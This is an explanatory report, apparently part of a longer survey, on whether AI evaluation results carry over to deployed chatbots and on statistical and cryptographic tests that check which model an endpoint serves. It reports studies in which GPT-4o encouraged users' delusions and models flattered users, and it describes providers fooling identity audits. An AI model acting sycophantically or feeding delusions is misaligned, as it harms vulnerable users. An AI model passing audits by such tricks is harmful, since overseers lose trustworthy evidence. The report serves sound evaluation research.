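The length of the test also affects the comparison. Through the API, GPT-4o encouraged delusions from the start, whereas in ChatGPT it began more carefully and got worse. After about turn 15, the two were equally bad. One assistant noted that the ChatGPT version recommended professional help in the first few turns, then began to escalate rapidly around turn seven. A five-turn comparison would have shown a large gap between the two versions, but not that the gap later closed.

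Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found gaps in both directions between API and website answers to a single question. In February 2026, they asked eight models, through both the API and the website, to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement starts from real ideas about evolution but concludes that ethnic groups need to protect themselves against migration and mixing, which evolutionary biology does not support. For two GPT-5.2 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each model's average ratings on the API and the website were within three points of each other. Gemini 3 Pro gave 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the website. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave 75.0 through the API, but on the website it answered 0 in 13 of 15 attempts and 40 and 42 in the other two.

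The researchers also included one well-established statement about evolution and one that biologists have long rejected. In both the API and the chatbot, the models rated the first at 95 or more on average and the second at 5 or less. An evaluator who compared the two using only these statements would have found no problem.

The study also found a refusal that an API test would have missed. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the ethnic statement in all 15 attempts on the website. Through the API, it rated the statement 25 in all 20 attempts.

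However, the API and website tests were not well matched. Scarso and colleagues set the API's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness, and used free accounts with default settings on the websites. Twenty API runs at temperature 0 are close to one run repeated 20 times, so their narrow spread is weak evidence of how much users' answers vary. The difference in temperature could also explain some of the smaller gaps, though it seems unlikely to turn a steady 75 into repeated zeros.

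### Advice to patients

Pu and colleagues compared the answers themselves rather than test scores, using the 50 patient questions mentioned earlier. In April 2026, they sent each question to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API, and collected 600 answers.

With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers averaged 377 words and the API's averaged 268. ChatGPT's answers also had more headings, lists and emojis, and were easier to read. With GPT-5.4, however, ChatGPT's answers had fewer headings and lists than the API's and were harder to read. They averaged 451 words against the API's 425, but only because they included a short preamble about how ChatGPT would approach the question. Without the preamble, they averaged 380 words.

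The same reversal occurred in how often the models asked for more information. Doctors often need to do this before giving advice, so the difference could affect a patient's care. GPT-5.3 asked for more information in 76% of its answers in ChatGPT and 54% through the API. GPT-5.4 asked in 52% of its answers in ChatGPT and 77% through the API. An auditor who used the GPT-5.3 results to correct GPT-5.4's API figure would have moved it in the wrong direction.

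Pu and colleagues compared sources and medical content using *Jaccard overlap*, the number of items two answers share divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two answers each cite six web pages and share one, their overlap is 1/11, or about 9%. The baseline is the overlap between two answers from the same route, because a model's answers vary even when the question and route stay the same. For cited web pages, two GPT-5.4 answers overlapped by about 17% when they came from the same route and 11% when they came from different routes.

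The medical content differed much less. The researchers listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to what the patient had mentioned. For GPT-5.3, these lists overlapped by 65% when two answers came from the same route and by 62% when they came from different routes. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 62% and 59%. Switching routes therefore changed the content only slightly more than asking twice through the same route. The levels of care mentioned, from self-care to calling an ambulance, did not differ significantly between routes.

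This is the most reassuring result for anyone who relies on API tests, but it is limited. Pu and colleagues checked which treatments and levels of care an answer mentioned, not whether its advice was right. "Go to the emergency department now" and "go to the emergency department if it gets worse" would count as the same level of care. They also made dozens of comparisons without adjusting for the number, so some of the weaker differences may be due to chance, though the largest are too clear to be explained that way.

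The researchers added one more condition in August 2026, when they asked GPT-5.3 the questions in ChatGPT Health, a mode of ChatGPT designed for medical questions. They selected the mode by hand for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. An outsider would have trouble reproducing that rule through the API without first discovering it. When Health activated, the model asked for more information in 91% of its answers. The rate for nominally the same model was therefore 54%, 76% or 91%, depending on how the patient reached it.

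### Accounts with a history

These comparisons used new chats, with memory off or empty where the researchers could arrange it. Many people who use a chatbot every day have given it months of information about themselves. The comparisons therefore measured the gap between the API and a chatbot that had little information about its user, and the gap in ordinary use could be larger or smaller.

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) tested models both through APIs and through people's own chatbot accounts. Through the APIs, 22 models filled in 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian. Separately, 15 people completed the questionnaires themselves and then gave them to the chatbot they normally used. The study compared each chatbot's answers with its user's, not with the same model's answers through the API, so it can't show how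 much API and chatbot results differ.

The study might still show that chatbots adapt to their users, which would be a reason to distrust tests on empty accounts. Across 40 scales, each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's, with coefficients from 0.44 to 0.88. But nearly everyone probably scores high on some scales and low on others, in which case a chatbot's scores would also correlate with a stranger's. Comparing each person with the other participants' chatbots would show how much of the correlation is specific to a person and their own chatbot.

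### Rebuilding the chatbot through the API

Wang and colleagues tested whether the gap between API and chatbot results came from system prompts, sampling or reasoning, which are settings that an API caller can change. If it did, evaluators could copy the chatbot's settings and keep using the API.

The researchers started with system prompts that other people had extracted or published online, which may be incomplete or out of date. They had prompts for five of the seven systems and added them to the start of otherwise identical API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the chatbots. Agreement between repeated runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the chatbots' 94.8%.

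It did not bring the accuracy scores into line. The results for sycophancy show what went wrong. The table gives the share of pairs on which each model sided with both authors:

| | API without system prompt | API with circulated prompt | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 31.9% |
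| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 44.1% | 33.2% |

The circulated prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking's API result to within about two points of the chatbot's. It pushed Gemini's result too far, made almost no difference to Sonnet's, and moved the results for Opus and GPT-5.3 further from the chatbots'. The most extreme failure was on HellaSwag, where GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88.3% through the bare API and 91.3% in ChatGPT, but 63.0% through the API with the prompt.

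Across all five systems and nine tests, the text of the paper reports an average gap of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them, but the 45 individual gaps in its appendix average 3.8 and 4.2 points. By either count, the prompts did not help. Averaging the gaps with their signs, so that positive and negative ones can cancel, gives 3.4 points without the prompts and 0.5 with them. An evaluator who looked only at the signed average would think the reconstruction had nearly succeeded, even though the typical score was as far off as before.

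The researchers then tested four models on BBQ and HellaSwag at three temperatures and two values of *top-p*, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens from the random draw. Neither setting changed accuracy significantly. Changing how much the model reasons made a significant difference in one of eight cases, GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag, where scores varied by 2.2 points.

The largest gaps, however, were on WinoGrande and the sycophancy test, where the researchers did not vary these settings. Less reasoning time in ChatGPT might explain part of the WinoGrande gap, but probably not all of it. Even with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% through the API, ten points more than GPT-5.4 Thinking scored in ChatGPT.

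### No fixed correction works

A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is still useful, because its owner can subtract two. An API test would be just as useful if it erred by a constant amount. The results so far rule this out:

| Source | Measurement | API | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande accuracy | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Instant, BBQ accuracy | 91.5% | 93.9% |
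| Wang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, sycophancy | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | GPT-4o, harmful behaviour per reply | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.3, asks the patient for more information | 54% | 76% |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, asks the patient for more information | 77% | 52% |
| Scarso and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast, average rating of pseudo-science | 75.0 | 5.5 |
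| Scarso and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, average rating of pseudo-science | 15.0 | 35.7 |

These are some of the clearest differences, and many others were close to zero. But an evaluator with only an API result doesn't know whether the chatbot's result would be much different.

Wang and colleagues found that the API scored higher than the chatbot in most comparisons, but adjusting for this pattern does little to improve predictions of the chatbots' scores. When their API scores are used as the predictions, the average error over the 63 comparisons is 3.7 points. Subtracting the average gap of 3.4 points from every API score reduces the average error only to 3.4 points and makes 28 of the 63 predictions worse. Even this test favors the correction, because the average gap was calculated from the same data. A few very large differences account for much of that average, and most systems on most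 tests had gaps far from it.

A separate correction for each model or each kind of question would not be reliable either. GPT-5.3 Instant did 8.7 points better through the API than in the chatbot on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but 3.0 points worse on HellaSwag. Pu and colleagues held the questions constant and found that the gap changed sign from one model version to the next. Grok 4.1 Fast's gap on a single question grew from about 3 points in November 2025 to nearly 70 in February 2026. An evaluator would have to measure the correction on the current product for the behaviour in question, which would already give them a result from the product itself.

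### Different surroundings or a different model?

The main objection to all these studies is that the website and the API may run different checkpoints under the same name. If so, the researchers have compared two models and learnt little about the effects of system prompts, filters and other product layers.

None of the studies can rule this out, and Wang and colleagues avoid attributing the gaps to any single layer. Scarso and colleagues had particular trouble matching models. They paired a website mode labelled "Grok Expert" with an API version of Grok 4 identified by date.

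Their results for Grok also show how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings of the pseudo-scientific statement on the website ranged from 10 to 92. By the second week of November they were all between 70 and 75, while the average through the API had stayed at 24.8. The researchers attribute the change to an unannounced update, and mention that Musk had shared a post about changes to Grok's system prompts. But a different model, Grok 4 Fast, gave a rating of exactly 70 in all 20 API runs later that month. The website might have changed its instructions or begun to answer with Grok 4 Fast, and outside observers could not tell which.

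The match between the API model and the chatbot model is best documented for ChatGPT's faster models. OpenAI described the API endpoint that *LLM Spirals of Delusion* used for GPT-5 as pointing to the version "currently used in ChatGPT". Wang and colleagues and Pu and colleagues used the corresponding endpoint for GPT-5.3 Instant, and both found clear differences from ChatGPT. If that endpoint pointed to the checkpoint used in ChatGPT, as its name suggests, something else caused these differences. However, OpenAI could still send sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to another model.

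An endpoint that follows ChatGPT also changes when ChatGPT does. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* took its opening messages from an earlier test, Spiral-Bench, whose developer had run them on GPT-5's endpoint in August 2025. In that run, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. When the researchers repeated the test in early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. Different people ran the two tests, but GPT-4o's results were about the same in both, so a change in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. The change was larger than any difference the study found between the API and ChatGPT, and it happened while the name and route stayed the same.

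The researchers reached OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies. Scarso and colleagues started with the same service but stopped using it when ratings obtained through it differed by up to 10 points from those obtained through the companies' own APIs. Results from OpenRouter may therefore differ from those of OpenAI's own API, apart from any difference between that API and ChatGPT.

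Neither the wording nor an update between the two tests can explain much of the gap, because Wang and colleagues sent the same text to the API and the chatbot at almost the same time, without custom instructions. They also compared three accounts for each of four chatbots on BBQ and found no significant differences between accounts. The largest spread was in ChatGPT, where one account scored 90.7% and the others about 94%. The paper is inconsistent about whether each BBQ question had its own chat or all were asked in a single session, but extra runs with a new chat for every question gave nearly the same scores.

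The experiment with circulated prompts also shows that product layers can cause differences as large as those observed. Both sets of answers came through the API from a model with the same name, and only the instructions changed, yet Gemini's sycophancy rate tripled. This doesn't show that the chatbot's actual system prompt caused the gap between the API and the chatbot, because layers that outsiders cannot observe could also contribute.

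The uncertainty about whether the API and ChatGPT use the same weights matters more for some claims than for others. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently establish that the weights are the same, so outsiders can't show that ChatGPT's system prompt is what makes GPT-5.4 worse at WinoGrande. The two measurements are enough to show that GPT-5.4's API score overstates what ChatGPT users get on WinoGrande, whether the gap comes from different weights or from the setup around the model.

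The remedy depends on the cause. If the checkpoints differ, a provider could solve much of the problem by stating which snapshot its website uses and offering the same one through the API. If the difference comes from the software around the model, matching the snapshot would not fix it, and evaluators would also need the system prompt, routing rules and filters. Statistical tests of which model an endpoint serves can help distinguish these explanations. A company could test them more directly by running one checkpoint in the full product and then removing the system prompt, filters and routing one at a time.

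## Whether the tested model is the model being served

The transfer argument depends on the test and the product using the same weights, which researchers comparing APIs with chatbots had to take on trust. Evaluators can check this to some extent, because different weights tend to produce different text. How much they can learn depends on what has changed and whether they have a trustworthy copy of the original to compare with.

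### What one model name can cover

Suppose an evaluator tests a model called Lunch-2 in March, and a customer uses "Lunch-2" in June. The developer may have trained the model further in April and kept the name. A hosting company may have *quantised* the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to save memory and money. A reseller may have replaced Lunch-2 with a cheaper model, or may send one request in ten to the cheaper model and the rest to Lunch-2, which auditors call *partial substitution*. Or the customer may get exactly the tested weights, but from a server with a bug that corrupts some answers.

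Partial substitution is hard to notice because most answers really do come from the advertised model. If ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, the failure rate is a weighted average:

rate in use = (1 − ε) × original's rate + ε × substitute's rate

Suppose Lunch-2 recommends peanuts to allergic users 0.5% of the time and the substitute does so 5% of the time. If the substitute handles 10% of conversations (ε = 10%), allergic users get the bad advice 0.95% of the time, nearly double the tested rate.

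Quantisation can also hide behind an average, as it did when Singh's compressed models matched their originals' accuracy but got different questions right.

Some unofficial resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined these "shadow APIs". According to a summary of its results in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), about 45.8% of the endpoints failed an identity check, and one sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. An evaluator who tests GPT-5 through such a service may be testing a different model.

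### A preview and a release

The developer, too, can change the model. In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle set in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives a score of 75.7%, and 87.5% for a configuration with 172 times as much computing power.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize tested the public version, which scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). At medium effort, the model returned no answer for 7 of the 100 puzzles. ARC Prize counted these as wrong, but answering all seven correctly would have raised the score only to 60%.

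OpenAI confirmed that the o3 preview and the public o3 were different models. It had tuned the public o3 for chat and product use, added image input, and ran it with less computing power than the preview. The preview's training data had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI had not trained the public o3 on it directly. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the public o3's lower score came from its weights and how much from the smaller computing budget.

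The high-effort run could easily have hidden the drop. At that setting, the public o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, close to the preview's 87.5%. But the puzzles it finished first tended to be easier, so ARC Prize kept the figure off its leaderboard. If the 63 missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%.

### The right weights on a faulty server

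Between August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), infrastructure problems were the only cause. A check of the model's weights would presumably have found nothing wrong.

From 5 August, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic over its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai word. The third sometimes caused the step that picks out the most likely tokens to drop the most likely one. Whether this happened depended on such things as which operations ran before that step, so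 the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problems that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. A routing fault can also have little effect on an average score. In a hypothetical case where the wrong server lowers accuracy from 92% to 82%, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers overall accuracy by 0.08 points, and misrouting 16% lowers it by 1.6 points. Both drops are smaller than the standard error of a 200-question test at 92%, which is about 1.9 points.

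The fault also affected some users more than the average suggests, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so someone whose first request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again for follow-ups. An evaluator who runs a whole test in one session could therefore see almost none of the fault or a great deal of it, and the usual standard error, which assumes independent answers, would be too small. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic's remedy was to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the production systems.

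### Comparing two samples of text

Users complained about Claude for weeks before Anthropic found the bugs. A statistical test can be quicker if the auditor has a trusted version of the model for comparison. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a two-sample test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the trusted version and the suspect endpoint, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

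The test needs a measure of similarity between answers. Gao and colleagues line up two answers and count the positions where they have the same token. They then calculate

distance = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "noodles" 70% of the time and "soup" 30%, while the endpoint returns each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two endpoint answers with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and one of each with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.58 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.08. If the reference and the endpoint returned each answer with the same probability, the distance would be zero apart from chance. To see how large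 a distance chance alone produces, the auditor repeats the calculation on pairs of samples from the reference, or pools the two sets of answers and splits them at random.

The *power* of such a test is the probability that it flags an endpoint that differs. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, median power against quantised and watermarked copies was 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own model's text.) Power was much lower against the mildest compression, from 32 bits to 16. Swapping in a different model was easy to detect except within the Llama family, where power was about 75% for close relatives such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

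In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as deviating only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Eleven endpoints deviated, including all four of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

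The figure of about a third describes that market two years ago. A deviation is also a weak indicator of quality. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. *Real Money, Fake Models*, which used the same test alongside a second method, warns that a pass does not prove the provider is serving the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

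### One answer per prompt

Sending each prompt ten times costs money, and a dishonest provider could notice the repetition and send those requests to the model it claims to serve. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore use ordinary user questions as prompts and send each one only once.

For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and generates, say, 100 more with a copy of the claimed model on their own computer. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its tokens appear, then ranks the endpoint's answer against the 100. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37.

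When the endpoint serves the same model with the same settings, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many ranks near 1 would mean that the endpoint keeps producing words that are unlikely under the claimed model. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues report that their test has higher statistical power than the earlier test for the same number of API requests, including when an endpoint mixes answers from a 4-bit copy with answers from the original. Their test requires the claimed model's weights and decoding settings.

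### Honest providers also differ

Decoding settings make it hard to verify which model is being served. Two honest companies can serve the same weights with different temperatures, cutoffs for unlikely tokens, penalties for repeated words or default system prompts, and they seldom document all of these. Each choice changes the distribution of the text, so a sufficiently sensitive test of whether an endpoint matches one particular reference will flag many honest providers.

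The evidence suggests that the model being served often differs from the one tested. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers of a single open-weight model, they could tell 14 of 15 pairs of providers apart, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in low-level software. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and 10 pairs differed by more than he would expect even between different models. Some of these providers may have deliberately served a different model from the one they advertised, but nobody can tell from the output text alone.

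The differences an auditor should tolerate depend on the purpose of the audit. A customer who suspects fraud wants to know whether the provider is billing for one model and running another. That customer can ignore a change of temperature, as Zhang and colleagues do on the grounds that it earns the provider nothing. An evaluator can't ignore it so easily, since a different temperature or system prompt may change the failure rate. A fraud test that tolerates such changes checks whether the weights are the same, but not whether the rest of the system is.

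### API-TAIL, step by step

The most developed attempt to tolerate honest variation is *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. It is based on the idea that a changed setting makes all of an endpoint's answers somewhat more or less surprising, whereas partial substitution adds a few very surprising answers.

The auditor first collects 200 answers from the endpoint, one per prompt, and runs the claimed model locally to see what probability it would have given to each token. The *surprisal* of a token is minus the logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The model's own probabilities also determine how much surprisal to expect at each point and how much it should vary. These give every answer a standardised score:

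z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

In an artificially simple example, an answer has 30 tokens, and for each token the claimed model has a 90% chance of picking a likely option and a 10% chance of picking an unlikely one. A genuine answer should contain about three unlikely tokens, with a standard deviation of 1.64. An answer with eight has a z-score of (8 − 3)/1.64, or 3.04, so the claimed model would rarely have written it.

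The second step removes the effect of the provider's settings. If the provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, every answer looks too surprising. The auditor recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This adjustment also corrects for part of the effect of penalties and default system prompts, even though neither changes the temperature.

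Next, the auditor counts the answers whose score is still above 3. Genuine answers occasionally score that high, so the last step is to set a threshold for the count. The auditor runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, penalties, compressed weights and a default system prompt. For each configuration, simulated audits of 200 answers give the count that an honest endpoint would exceed only about 5% of the time. The threshold is the largest of these counts, which was between 5 and 8 depending on the model and answer length.

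Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it. They used both short answers at a fixed temperature and longer answers at the provider's default settings. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 0.069, and most were below 0.01. But when they left the penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of the short-answer audits.

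To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with genuine ones from a local copy. These are some of the results with 10% substitution:

| Claimed model, type of answer | Substitute | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.71 |
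| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations the researchers tried. The test clearly failed only on Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, when its long answers came from the developer's platform. It caught that substitute only 7% of the time, even with 25% substitution. The same release was fairly easy to catch when its long answers came from another provider, so detection depends on both the substitute model and how a company serves it. This gap matters to evaluators because a provider that is slow to update, or that rolls back a release, would serve this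 kind of substitute.

The false-alarm rates also depend on the 26 endpoints actually serving the models they advertised. Mei and colleagues judged this from the providers' documentation and metadata and a short check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. If an endpoint had been serving a substitute that the test can't detect, its low flag rate would have counted as a success.

The endpoints that the researchers set aside as special cases show that an evaluator can't assume a flagged endpoint has the wrong weights or an unflagged one has the original precision. One Qwen provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. The test almost never flagged three Qwen providers that used 4-bit weights, but it flagged four Gemma providers with 4-bit weights in between 2% and 36% of long-answer audits. These results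 aren't in themselves a defect in the test, which was built to catch substitution.

Under the same broad range of legitimate settings, the two older tests had no power to detect 10% substitution. The comparison is not neutral, because Gao's and Zhu's groups designed those tests for a narrower question and Mei and colleagues had to adapt them. Zhu and colleagues had found that their own test outperformed Gao's, and Zhang and colleagues find that theirs outperforms both on nearly every measure, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

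### Closed models

The rank test and *API-TAIL* both need the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on GPT or Claude. Newer methods use a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own API, instead of a local copy, and identify a model by its characteristic behavior.

When asked to choose at random, language models favor some answers over others, and these biases differ from model to model. Bruckner used the differences to identify models. He asked 165 of them for things like a random number between 1 and 100 or a random animal, in four languages, and compared how often each answer came up. With the cut-off set to make the two error rates equal, his method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of substitutes. That is good for a survey that cost $34.44, but not accurate enough to justify accusing anyone. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints were fake, the method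 would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 genuine ones.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use similar questions with a fixed list of choices. An audit takes 250 requests and costs at most about five cents for the models they priced. Zhang and colleagues ask for random strings and calculate beforehand how many requests they need. Suppose the substitute answers a fraction ε of requests, and a fraction q of its answers are ones the original would practically never give. The chance of seeing none of those answers in m requests is then (1 − εq)^m. By the rule of three, the auditor needs about 3/(εq) requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 10% substitution and a q of 0.9, that is about 33 requests.

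Closely related models are rarely so easy to tell apart. The auditor usually has to detect a slight shift in how often common answers appear. The number of requests needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the substituted share, ε, quadruples it. Zhang and colleagues classed 54 of their 272 model pairs as hard cases, partly because the paired models were related.

These methods are useful for checking a reseller's model against the developer's. They are much less useful for determining whether ChatGPT and OpenAI's API run the same checkpoint, which the comparison of APIs with chatbots left open. The chatbot has a system prompt and other layers that the API lacks, and Miao and colleagues found that changed settings can make their test reject an endpoint even when the model is the same. A mismatch between ChatGPT and the API would therefore be expected whether or not the weights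 were the same, so a match despite those layers would be more informative. The 250 requests would fit into two of the three-hour windows that Wang and colleagues used for automated browsing. But Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason before they answer, so his version of the test would not work for many of the leading products.

An outsider can more easily check whether a closed model has changed over time. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample can come from the same API at an earlier date. An evaluator could save a few hundred answers on the day of the evaluation, then repeat the prompts before anyone quotes the result. This would probably have shown that the GPT-5 endpoint's behaviour reversed within two months, but not why.

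### Ordinary text and rare behaviour

Even if the served model passes one of these tests, its rare failures may differ from the tested model's.

A sample of 200 responses is far too small to reliably detect a change in rare failures. By the rule of three, a kind of answer that never appears in the sample could still make up 1.5% of the model's responses. If the tested version fails 0.03% of the time and the served version fails 1% of the time, the served version is more than 30 times as bad, but the auditor would expect to see only two failures in the sample. Two odd answers are well below the threshold in *API-TAIL*, and they might not even look odd, because a dangerous answer can consist of ordinary words.

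The measure of similarity can also miss differences that matter, because Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their distance can be zero for two different distributions. Suppose one model says "peanuts: avoid" or "rice: fine", each half the time, and another says "peanuts: fine" or "rice: avoid", each half the time. In both, the first word is "peanuts" half the time and the second word is "avoid" half the time. Comparing them position by position shows no difference, even with unlimited data, although one of the models is dangerous. Such an exact match is unlikely in practice because real answers are longer and more varied.

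A dishonest provider could also fake a match. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass identity checks. Its fingerprint matched, though its other abilities presumably did not. Miao and colleagues note that a provider that recognises the audit questions can send them to the genuine model, so auditors may be testing a different model from the one customers get.

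The case for these tests is stronger when nobody is trying to evade them. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a small set of programming examples, then compared its continuations of Wikipedia articles with those of the original model. Their test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the training data, although the training had nothing to do with Wikipedia. Further training seems to affect a model's output on subjects well outside the training data. A developer who quietly retrains a model to change how it handles medical questions may therefore also change how it continues an article about a bank, and an inexpensive test on ordinary text could reveal the new checkpoint.

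These tests are therefore a reasonable way to warn an evaluator that the old results may be out of date. After a warning, the evaluator still has to measure the rare behaviour itself. The quickest way to start is to send the served model the prompts that caused failures in the tested one.

### Proof of which model ran

All these tests rely on inferring the weights from the model's output. A provider could instead prove which weights it used. If the weights and settings matched those tested, the model's rare behaviour would also match, including on prompts nobody has tried.

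One way to do this is *hardware attestation*. Some processors can compute a *hash* of the software and data they have loaded and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The hash is a short code that changes if any part of the software or data changes. The evaluator would record the hash of the model they tested, and a customer could later check that the server reports the same one. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so this would work for closed models. In a 2025 study cited by both Bruckner and Zhang et al., Cai and colleagues treat trusted hardware as the answer to substitution that text-based tests can't reliably detect.

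A second way uses cryptography. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, and each answer comes with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the hardware. The obstacle is the time needed to compute the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier with 68 million parameters. Llama 3 70B has about a thousand times as many parameters, and it makes a new prediction for every token. Mei and colleagues list more recent methods that verify a model's output with the provider's help. These methods allow for small rounding differences between chips, which would make an exact comparison fail.

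Both approaches require the provider's cooperation, so an outsider can't impose them on a chat website. They also verify only what the provider includes. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt or the filters, although the provider could have the chip measure those too. The attestation would also have to cover every server that handles customers' requests, or a router could send some requests to unattested servers.

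Attesting the weights would not have prevented Anthropic's faults in 2025, because the servers would have reported the correct hash even while the software occasionally discarded the most likely token. A proof of the whole computation could have caught that error if it covered the token-selection step and was written for the program the engineers intended rather than the faulty one they were running.

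## Smaller, earlier and purpose-built models as proxies

Identity tests help when someone may have swapped the model without saying so. Evaluators also knowingly test one model as a proxy for another, and whether the proxy leads them to the right answer depends on the question. Suppose a developer plans to train a large model to recommend lunches and trains a small one first. The small model may well show which of two recipe collections makes better training data, but it is a much poorer guide to how often the large model will recommend peanuts to allergic users.

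Four kinds of proxy suit four different questions:

| Proxy | Question | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model of the same family | Which training data or design will work better at full size? | Ranking |
| Earlier checkpoint of the same model | Is training making a behaviour more or less common? | New version better or worse |
| Variant with refusals trained away | What could the model do if its refusals failed? | Behaviour can occur; with skilled testers, a bound on ability |
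| Model with a planted flaw | Can a detection method find this kind of flaw? | Detection can occur |

All four have different weights from the product, so none of them supports a claim about the product's failure rate without further evidence.

### From small models to large ones

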